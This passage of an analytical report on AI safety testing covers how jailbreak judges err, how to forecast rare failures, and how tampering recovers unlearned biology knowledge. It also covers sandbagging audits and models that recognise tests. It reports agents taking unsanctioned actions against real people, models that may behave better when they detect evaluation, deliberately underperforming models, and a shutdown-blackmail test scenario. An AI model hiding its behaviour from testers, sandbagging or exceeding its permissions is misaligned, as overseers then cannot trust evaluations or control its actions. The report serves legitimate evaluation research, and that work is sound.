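In biology, the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a jailbreak that worked every time would score only about 67 per cent, too low to count as universal. The judge must do better than this on the strongest attacks, since ten of them passed the biology threshold on Grok 4.3. Even so, the absence of biological jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

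The judge missed successful attacks at similar rates on Gemini and Grok, so these misses cannot easily explain the gap between the models. Successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models were so rare that there were few cases for checking the judge.

False alarms cause a different problem when a search keeps only its best result. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2.3 per cent of harmless replies and its errors are independent. A program that makes 25 attempts, all of them failures, still has a 44 per cent chance of at least one apparent success:

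1 − 0.977²⁵ ≈ 0.44

A search that learns from the scores can make this worse by steering towards replies that fool the judge. Panfilov and colleagues reduced the risk by using a separate judge to grade all the replies afterwards. They also found that a better judge inside the search hardly changed the success rate over 25 attempts, and helped only when they had to pick one prompt in advance.

Competitions create another bias. In the 2025 competition, an AI system made the first decision, which participants could appeal to human experts. Participants had reason to appeal if they were wrongly refused a prize but not if they were wrongly awarded one, so the count of 62,000 may be somewhat high. The organisers used a stricter judge when they selected attacks to replay.

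Most judges also don't check whether harmful instructions are correct. Older research found, somewhat reassuringly, that jailbreaks made models' answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable.

### What 10,000 clean tests allow

Suppose a tester draws 10,000 prompts at random from ordinary use and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^10,000. The highest rate that would still give a clean result 5 per cent of the time is the solution to

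(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05

which is *p* ≈ 3/10,000. In general, *n* clean trials give an upper limit of about 3/*n* at 95 per cent confidence, a result that statisticians call the rule of three.

At a billion conversations, a failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that. To bring the upper limit down to one expected failure in a billion conversations, the tester would need about 3 billion clean trials. A judge that misses failures raises the limit. With the 23.6 per cent miss rate above, 10,000 apparently clean trials can't rule out a failure rate of about 3.9 in 10,000, or 390,000 failures in a billion conversations.

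This calculation assumes that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which is roughly true of ordinary users if the tester samples well, but not of an adversary. The rule of three limits the average chance of failure over ordinary prompts. An adversary looks for the prompt most likely to make the model fail, and you can infer almost nothing from the average about how likely that prompt is to cause a failure.

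Suppose one prompt in a million always makes the model fail. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 99 per cent chance of containing none of them. Ordinary users would cause about 1,000 failures in a billion conversations. An attacker who found one of these prompts could make the model fail every time and share the prompt with others.

The same arithmetic applies to FAR.AI's finding of no universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations. If those combinations were representative, up to 0.3 per cent of all 100 million, or 300,000, could still be universal jailbreaks. An attacker would need only one and would not have to search at random.

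### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Developers can learn more from a clean test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a prompt may still have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this probability for each prompt and use it to predict what will happen over many more prompts. If the probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, and the model answers each prompt once, then

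chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

Small risks add up over many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63 per cent.

Some prompts are far riskier than others, so the forecast depends mainly on the worst ones. Let *Q*(*n*) be the failure probability that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Drawing on the statistics of extreme events, the researchers assume that for large *n*

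−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*^(−β)

They fit *C* and β to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the curve. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and by this rule it shrinks by another third each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then have a failure probability of about 0.2 per cent, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7 per cent.

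Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, using prompts that asked about dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method based on the average prompt.

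A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test that finds no failures gives a developer no estimate by itself. The method could be very useful for deciding whether a behaviour needs attention before release. It is much less certain at the scale of a billion conversations. The researchers never extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000, and going from 1,000 prompts to a billion means a factor of a million. They expect the method to work over that range, but an error in β distorts the forecast more the further it is extended. In most of the experiments, they also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes less computation than the probability of any harmful answer. Like the rule of three, the forecast assumes that the prompts keep coming from the same source, so it does not cover attackers who adapt.

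### Agents, images and long tasks

Agents give attackers more ways to attack a model. An agent reads web pages, emails and files, and an attacker who controls one of these may be able to give it instructions without talking to it. In the 2025 competition, these indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for direct ones. The difference was largest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. FAR.AI's tests covered only chat, so its results may not hold for the same models working as agents.

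Images make the search space much larger. A colour picture of a thousand by a thousand pixels has about 10^7,200,000 possible versions, compared with 10^500 for the hundred-token prompts. Pixels can also change by tiny amounts, so they suit gradient search well. A filter that reads only text will miss the contents of an image unless the developer converts it to text first.

Long tasks make failures more likely and testing slower. If an agent has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 63 per cent chance of going wrong at least once in 1,000 steps. Running an hour-long task 10,000 times would take 417 days on a single machine, so testers can run far fewer trials than they can for short tasks. If they run 100 and see no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent by the rule of three. Judging each run also takes more work, because the judge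 has to follow a long series of actions and decide which ones caused harm.

Realistic tests of agents can also do real damage. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge from July 2026 in which the agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. AISI ran it 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Cutting off the internet would have prevented this, but it would also have made the test less like the conditions in which people use agents. At that rate of failure, a tester who ran the challenge only five times would have had about a 65 per cent chance of missing the problem.

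## Testing a model by altering it

Model tampering means changing a model's weights or activations to see what it can then do. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on one set of biology questions because it refused to answer them. OpenAI then trained a copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, and the copy scored above human experts, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). An evaluator who could only send prompts would have needed a jailbreak to get any answers, and even a jailbreak would not have shown what the extra training could add.

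### Ways to alter a model

The most common method is fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on chosen data. The data might be examples of the behaviour being tested, related material or even harmless text. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, a version that needs less computing power, keeps the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that it adds to them.

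Evaluators can also leave the weights as they are and perturb the activations. They use gradients to look for a change δ that makes a target answer more likely:

maximise log P(target answer | *h* + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The limit ε keeps the change small. This search optimises the result directly, whereas a steering vector usually comes from contrasting prompts. The search can also put the model in states that no prompt would produce.

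A third option is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. Wallace and colleagues made one by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. Refusals fell almost to zero, with no loss on general benchmarks. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that developers can use the same helpful-only model to evaluate many capabilities, whereas they have to repeat capability-specific fine-tuning for each one. But evaluators still have to prompt a helpful-only model to find its capabilities, so they can miss any that are hidden by something other than refusal.

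To compare ways of exposing hidden capabilities, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning worked best, according to a post about the paper. Prompts with worked examples did fairly well, and activation steering was not effective. The researchers also made some models harder to unlock by disrupting their internal processing. On open-ended coding tasks, only fine-tuning or training away refusals exposed these models' hidden capability.

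### Recovering knowledge after unlearning

Unlearning is training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with eight billion weights, to remove hazardous biology knowledge. They saved eight versions of the model from each training run and added one model from another team, for a total of 65 models.

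They measured the hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test, on which the original model scored 70 per cent and guessing gives 25. To rate each method, they calculated

unlearning score = (drop in hazardous knowledge − drop in general ability) / (original hazardous score − guessing score)

A perfect method would score 1. The best one, representation rerouting, scored (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 ≈ 0.96.

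The researchers then tried to bring the knowledge back with eleven attacks. In five, they searched for inputs using gradients, another language model or human ingenuity. In the other six, they tampered with the model. Two of these perturbed its activations, one deleted its least important weights, one fine-tuned it on harmless encyclopaedia text, and two fine-tuned it on biology papers, with LoRA or in full. The table shows the best version of four of the eight methods.

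| Unlearning method | Hazardous knowledge after unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper attack resistance (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

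An evaluator who relied on prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge, yet tampering recovered nearly all of it. TAR resisted tampering much better but left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

For six of the eight methods, a single update of the weights, based on 64 passages, raised the score by more than 25 percentage points. The paper says that all its fine-tuning took 16 updates or fewer, although its appendix lists some runs of 25 to 50. Tampering also took less computation than searching for prompts. The paper counts at most 16 passes for each fine-tuning attack, while the most compute-intensive prompt search ran the model thousands of times.

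### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

Tampering tests would be useful for closed models too if they showed how a model would respond to new prompts. Che and colleagues found that the milder changes, such as deleting weights or training on harmless text, worked best on the models most vulnerable to input attacks. Fine-tuning on biology was usually stronger than any of the five input attacks, and the better of its two forms at least matched the best of them on 64 of the 65 models.

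A harder test compared fine-tuning with an attack that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team. Fine-tuning matched or beat the attack on 60 of the 65 models and did worse on the other five. It therefore gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can do, but not a guaranteed upper limit.

The researchers also tried to predict the worst result of any input attack from the results of a few other attacks. Including tampering attacks among four predictors modestly raised the correlation, from 0.77 to 0.83, which increased the variation explained from about 59 to 69 per cent. More encouragingly, three underlying factors accounted for 89 per cent of the variation across all eleven attacks, so a few well-chosen tests might replace many.

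All 65 models descend from one small model, and most are snapshots of the same eight training runs, so they provide much less independent evidence than 65 unrelated models would. The predictions also carried over poorly to a different biology test. In a parallel experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat input attacks, but the sample was too small to show a clear correlation.

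### Stronger tests in 2026

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five with added defences. It ran nine tampering attacks on every model, with 40 settings for each attack. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing they were.

A result counted only if the model's score on a general exam fell by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack can look successful even when it has badly damaged the model's general ability. In one run without the limit, Qwen3-8B's exam score fell from 59 to 18 per cent. A model in that state might agree to help with anything but be of little use.

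Even with the rule, every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller set of tests, where harmful fine-tuning brought Llama-3-70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81. These tests covered only two larger models and one or two attacks.

A defence could look much better under a weakened attack than under the full one. One tuned defence held Qwen3-8B to 0.07 under a weakened attack, but under the full attack every model reached at least 0.82 against both defences that Hossain and colleagues tested this way.

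A defence can also resist one kind of change and fail against another. SEAM makes harmful fine-tuning damage a model's general ability by pushing the gradients for harmful and harmless tasks in opposite directions. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) removed the internal direction associated with refusal from a SEAM-protected Llama model, without any fine-tuning. The share of harmful requests it answered rose from at most 2 per cent to between 73 and 96 per cent on three benchmarks. These figures count a request as answered if any of 96 settings worked, but trying ten well-chosen settings gave almost the same result. Kuo and colleagues explain that fine-tuning often only removes refusals from a model that already has the harmful knowledge, so a defence against learning may do little to protect it.

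As with prompts, a success proves that the change is enough to produce the capability, but a failure proves little, because a different dataset, a longer run or a simpler method might have worked.

### Revealing a capability or teaching it

Even when a model shows a capability after training, the training may have taught it that capability rather than revealed it. This distinction matters most for closed models, whose users can reach only the capabilities the model already has. It may not matter to an attacker who has the weights, provided that teaching the model takes few resources.

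Some of Che and colleagues' runs used hazardous biology papers, which might have contained a few of the answers. The single-update result is harder to explain this way, because its 64 passages came from papers without hazardous material.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a more direct control. They trained unlearned models on some of the missing facts and tested them on others that nobody could work out from the first group. One dataset contained the years of twentieth-century events, and learning the date of one event says almost nothing about the date of another. They split each dataset into five groups of 157 questions, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and calculated

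recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

with both models given the same training first. For knowledge from the original training data, they recovered at least 88 per cent with every unlearning method, as long as the unlearning had not done much damage to general ability. The ratio is somewhat flattering because it includes lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80 per cent on four-option questions, a model that had lost every fact would still have a recovery rate of 31 per cent. But 88 per cent is far above that, so most of the facts must still have been in the weights.

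Deeb and Roger also warn that testing unlearning on facts recently added by fine-tuning could make it look more robust than it is.

Researchers can also compare the altered model with one that never had the skill. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) reports that models trained to lose the ability to model stories with a twist relearned it from fewer examples than a control model needed to learn it. This control is rarely practical for a frontier model because it requires training a second model without the relevant data.

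Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much information the model takes in during training:

EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − *n* × *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the model's error on example *i* just before it trains on that example, *n* is the number of examples, and *L* is the finished model's average error on new ones. Errors are in bits, and a pure guess on a yes-or-no question has an error of one bit.

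Suppose two models train on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and both go from guessing, an error of 1 bit, to an error of 0.1 bits. The first reaches 0.1 bits after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 bits. The second improves steadily over the whole run, with an average error of 0.55 bits, so its EDL is 1,000 × 0.45 = 450 bits. Both finish with the same score, but the first probably had the skill before training.

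*Bits That Count* reports that, across several model families and types of task, revealing a capability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching one, and sometimes a single example was enough. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original and the fully fine-tuned model. So few parameters seem unlikely to hold a complex new skill.

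A low EDL does not prove that the model already had the ability. Donoway and colleagues show that one example can rule out many possible rules, so a model might learn a simple rule quickly from scratch. Early gains can also come from learning the format of the answers.

Evaluators face the same ambiguity when they suspect that a model is deliberately underperforming. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every model that researchers had built to underperform. But a large improvement did not reliably indicate deliberate underperformance, because training can improve honest models too. The method also needs a correct demonstration, which evaluators may not have for open-ended tasks or tasks that no human can do.

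### Cost and danger as models grow

Full fine-tuning takes much more memory than running a model. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per weight to hold the weights, their gradients and running averages. A model with eight billion weights then needs 128 gigabytes, which fits on two 80-gigabyte GPUs. A model with a trillion weights needs 16 terabytes, or 200 of those GPUs, not counting the memory needed to process text. LoRA avoids most of the extra memory but still requires loading the whole model.

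A thorough test also requires many runs. TamperBench uses nine attacks with 40 settings each, or 360 runs per model. That is manageable for a model with eight billion weights but very expensive for one with a trillion.

Removing a model's refusals can cost far less than adding a dangerous skill. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) reports a cost of about $25 to weaken refusals in a model with 31 billion weights. Wallace and colleagues assumed a computing budget of at least a million dollars when they estimated what a sophisticated attacker could add to gpt-oss. An evaluator who can afford only the cheaper test will learn what the model can already do, but not what a well-funded group could train it to do.

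An altered model is a hazard, and more so when it is large. For *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the safeguards from models with 0.5 to 405 billion weights. The gap in dangerous capability between the safeguarded and stripped versions widened with size. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. OpenAI kept its altered versions of gpt-oss private. These risks give developers some reason to be cautious about allowing such tests, as does the access to model internals that many of the tests require.

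### Open-weight models

Anyone can alter an open-weight model, so testing only the released version underestimates the risk. Yet in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

OpenAI trained gpt-oss on biology problems with a web browser and on hacking challenges with a terminal. The fine-tuned model was generally weaker than OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help to create known threats. OpenAI concludes in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold even after robust fine-tuning.

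This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training methods. But it comes from a failed attempt, and attackers can later try newer methods on the same weights. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss added little to the risk from other open models. It had not fine-tuned those other models, so it probably underestimated what they could do, which if anything strengthens the finding.

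Defences against such fine-tuning have not helped much. Their developers often report that they withstand thousands of fine-tuning examples, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues find that the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps when other researchers attacked them. Filtering dangerous material out of the original training data looks more durable, and some filtered models have resisted thousands of steps. An attacker may still need only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome that resistance, although collecting suitable training data could be harder.

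An attacker may not need to restore the missing knowledge. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe a model that had never learned about biological threats but could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. A realistic tampering test should therefore also give the model the documents and search tools an attacker would have.

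## Models that recognise they are being tested

A behavioural test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in ordinary use, and a model that recognises the test may not. Suppose it recognises a share *a* of the test scenarios, and misbehaves at rate *r*₁ in those and at rate *r*₂ in the rest. Testers then measure

measured rate = *a* × *r*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *r*₂

If the model recognises nine scenarios in ten as tests, behaves perfectly in those and misbehaves in 5 per cent of the others, testers measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5 per cent. Users whose requests the model takes for real would see misbehaviour ten times as often. Running more tests doesn't correct the underestimate, because it reduces only random error. If the model recognises every scenario, the measured rate doesn't depend on *r*₂, the rate at which the model misbehaves when it takes a request for real.

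Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". It can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may play along with it.

### Apollo's tests of Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for misalignment, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later. According to a summary that Apollo co-wrote for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often stated that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little more about the model's alignment without substantial, time-consuming further experiments. It gave no formal assessment, and the summary says readers should not treat the tests as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

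That seems the right decision, because a clean result from a model that keeps mentioning the test is worth very little. Time was also part of the problem, since Anthropic had published the system card by 6 February, eleven days after the second delivery.

AISI spent three working days testing whether an early version would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage and also measured evaluation awareness in three ways.

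| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks out the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single conversation as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated about a fifth as often as its predecessors but was better at recognising an evaluation when asked. A tester who counted only the mentions would have thought the problem was going away. The last row is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, because a model that answers "evaluation" more readily would also score higher on it. The two-way choice doesn't have this weakness. Apollo saw a lot of stated awareness and AISI saw little, so the rate depends on the scenario.

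Anthropic had met the same problem in its own tests. Willison (2025) quoted the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios because the model had clearly recognised all three as tests. The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 states its awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. It also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and of reasoning about being graded in Claude Mythos 5, which the model does not always state.

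### Does awareness grow with model size?

If larger models are better at recognising tests, behavioural testing will become less reliable as models grow. Much of the evidence comes from a probe that Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues built for Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). They used about 200 pairs of short exchanges that differed in the answer. For example, a question about whether the model knows it is being evaluated was answered "yes" in one version and "no" in the other. They subtracted the average activations for one set of versions from those for the other to get a direction. They then scored 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half from evaluations and half from ordinary use, by averaging the projection onto this direction over all the tokens. The AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier that used only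 prompt length.

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights. They scored each model by its best layer:

score = |AUROC − 0.5|

They reported that this score rises as a power of model size across four families (Gemma 3, Phi-3, GPT-OSS and Llama 3.1), and suggested using the trend to forecast how larger models will behave. They left out Alibaba's Qwen models, whose scores didn't rise with size, because earlier work suggested that benchmark questions had leaked into Qwen's training data. Of the four families, only Gemma seems to have been tested at more than two sizes, so the trend depends heavily on comparisons between families.

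In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested more model sizes per family with the same kind of probe and the same 400 prompts. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from an evaluation, a task on which guessing gives 50 per cent accuracy.

| Model | Best AUROC | Position of best layer (0 = first, 1 = last) | Correct when asked |
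|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.02 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.03 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.38 | 51% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.43 | 52% |

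With 400 prompts, each AUROC has a margin of error of roughly 0.05, so the difference between the two largest Qwen models could be due to chance, but the fall in Gemma 2 is too large for that. The highest score belongs to one of the smallest models. Manek also checked whether the Qwen models had memorised the dataset by giving them the first 60 per cent of a question and comparing their continuations with the rest. There was no sign of memorisation, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

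The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Qwen 2.5 is the only family both tested, and neither found a steady rise in awareness there. They tested different generations of Google's and Meta's models. Manek's results are good evidence against a universal law, but they don't show that awareness stays flat or falls in the models Chaudhary and colleagues measured.

### More than one ability

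Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models from seven families, though some experiments used only 35. They showed each model 500 chat transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. Twenty-four models beat chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. A tenfold increase in size added only about 0.07 to a model's AUROC, while training to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17 when models from the same family were compared.

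The researchers compared six measures of awareness across the models, and only one of the 15 pairwise correlations was significant. Models that were good at spotting evaluations in transcripts were no more likely than others to have a strong probe signal (ρ = −0.11). Measures of a single ability should rise and fall together, and these mostly did not, so a scaling law for one may not hold for another.

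Models that were better at spotting evaluations were less swayed by the framing of harmful requests. This was the only strong correlation, at −0.79, and it held after the researchers accounted for model size. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of harmful requests in their original form and 13.2 per cent when the prompt mentioned that a grader would assess the reply. That fits the worry that models behave better when they know they are being tested. But compliance fell even further, to 12.2 per cent, when the prompt presented the situation as real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few models, including by 30 percentage points in Qwen2-7B. The models apparently respond to several cues about stakes and consequences, not only to signs of a test.

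Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied how models recognise a test. They asked six models with 1 to 14 billion weights to classify prompts and explain their reasoning, then had a larger model sort the explanations. In models below five billion weights, more than 90 per cent of the reasons concerned format, such as multiple-choice options, or obviously artificial details. In the larger ones, about 60 per cent did, and about 35 per cent involved remembering a benchmark or working out the purpose of the prompt. Chaudhary also worked on the power-law study.

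A model's explanation may not match how it reached its answer, so the researchers also used gradients to find which tokens had the most influence in two Phi-3 models. The top 5 per cent of tokens carried about 70 per cent of the signal in the smaller model and 45 per cent in the larger one. This is consistent with larger models relying less on a few format markers and more on the whole prompt, although two models from one family are limited evidence.

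### How the choice of probe affects the answer

Nguyen and colleagues used six different training sets to build probes for the same 70-billion-parameter model and tested them on the same prompts. The best AUROC for each set ranged from 0.642 to 0.829. That range is wider than the gap between the best and worst Qwen models in Manek's table, and slightly wider than the whole fall in Gemma 2. A researcher who changed only the training set could produce a difference as large as the disputed effects of model size.

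The scoring rules also differ. Chaudhary and colleagues measured the distance from 0.5 in either direction, so a layer that ranks the prompts backwards, with an AUROC of 0.2, scores 0.3. Manek took the highest AUROC, which ignores such a layer. A model whose layers range from 0.2 to 0.6 would look very aware under the first rule but barely aware under the second. Both studies also chose the best layer using the same prompts they scored it on, so larger models, which have more layers, get more chances of a lucky result.

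Some of these probes may detect only vocabulary. In Qwen 2.5 14B, Manek's probe worked best at the first of 48 layers, which it read before the attention step. No information has moved between tokens at that point, so each token's vector depends only on the token itself, and a probe that averages those vectors is just adding up scores for individual words. Manek suggests that large models may represent the distinction more abstractly, but this result is evidence against that, because an AUROC of 0.754 seems to be possible from vocabulary alone.

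Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the role of format on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained in the usual way, on benchmark questions and casual user requests, flagged 98.8 per cent of benchmark questions as evaluations. It also flagged 94.5 per cent of ordinary user requests that Devbunova had rewritten as benchmark-style questions, but none of the evaluation prompts written as casual conversation. Rewriting requests in a formal, academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was reacting to the template. After Devbunova added both kinds of mismatched prompt to the training data, the probe flagged 7.2 per cent of the rewritten requests and all of the conversational evaluations.

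The retrained probe may also rely on a shortcut, because all the conversational evaluation prompts came from one collection of dialogues, which a probe could learn to recognise. Still, the first result is a serious problem for the scaling studies. Nayan and colleagues ran their models on the same four groups of prompts, and the best AUROC was only 0.622. Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 on chat transcripts to 0.508, which is close to guessing.

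Both trends could be real if small models rely on format and larger ones increasingly use context. A probe that mostly detects format could then weaken with model size while a probe that detects context grows stronger. Nobody has tested this explanation across a full range of sizes, and the models in Singh and Chaudhary's study are all small.

A probe score also can't replace reading a model's replies. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found a layer in each of six models, with 7 to 49 billion weights, where a probe could separate evaluations from ordinary chats with an AUROC above 0.7. They then gave the models 1,000 prompts from an honesty test and had a judge score the replies for stated awareness of being tested. The two scores were almost unrelated, with a correlation below 0.19 at every layer, and in four of the six models a random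 direction correlated with the judge's scores at least as strongly as the probe did. This is partly because at least 93.9 per cent of each model's replies showed no awareness, which left little to predict.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which tokens it reads. In the middle layers of Nvidia's Nemotron-49B, the probe performed close to chance when Heidari and colleagues used the last token, but it worked when they averaged over the whole prompt.

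### Measuring awareness that a model does not state

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into text, don't need a training set of tests and ordinary chats. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. It declined without mentioning that this might be a test, but the NLA's explanation of the model's activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

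To measure how often such cases occur, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and generated an explanation for each token. A grader then checked each explanation for signs that the model recognised it was being tested, ignoring remarks about the task's format or subject. A transcript counted as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 explanations contained such signs. Two of the researchers labelled 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent.

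Anthropic reports that, by this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware of being tested on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. In a test of whether it would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the rate was 16 per cent, although the model never stated any suspicion. On real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data, the rate was below 1 per cent. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model stated no awareness.

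Nobody can observe what a model really believes, so the researchers ran three checks on whether the measure moves in the right direction.

- They compared evaluations with real use. Besides the consumer conversations, they looked at 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude Code, the company's coding tool. The measure flagged two, and both were about designing evaluations.
- They steered the model towards or away from a direction for being tested, in six evaluations. The measured rate rose or fell as expected in all six, including some where the model stated no awareness.
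- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. The rate was the same or lower in every case, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

These checks are useful, but each result has another possible explanation. Tests differ from real conversations in format as well as purpose, and the original prompts differ from the rewritten ones in the same ways, so the NLA could be reacting to format, as Devbunova's probe did. The steering check is partly circular because the researchers added a "testing" vector at every layer, including the one the NLA reads, so the NLA may have just described that vector.

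Nor is the measure calibrated: a rate of 26 per cent does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 26 per cent of the time. The number depends on how many tokens the researchers read. If hits were independent and equally likely in every transcript, 26 per cent would mean that about 0.6 per cent of tokens gave a hit:

1 − (1 − 0.006)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26

Reading 100 tokens would then raise the rate to about 45 per cent, even if the model did not change. Sampling can also miss suspicions that are explicit in the model's output, as happened in the blackmail test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

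An easier option is to ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because a model questioned afterwards can put together clues it had not considered while acting, and because a deceptive model could lie. Those are good reasons, but an NLA also makes many false claims, so it seems sensible to use both methods.

### Steering the model away from suspicion

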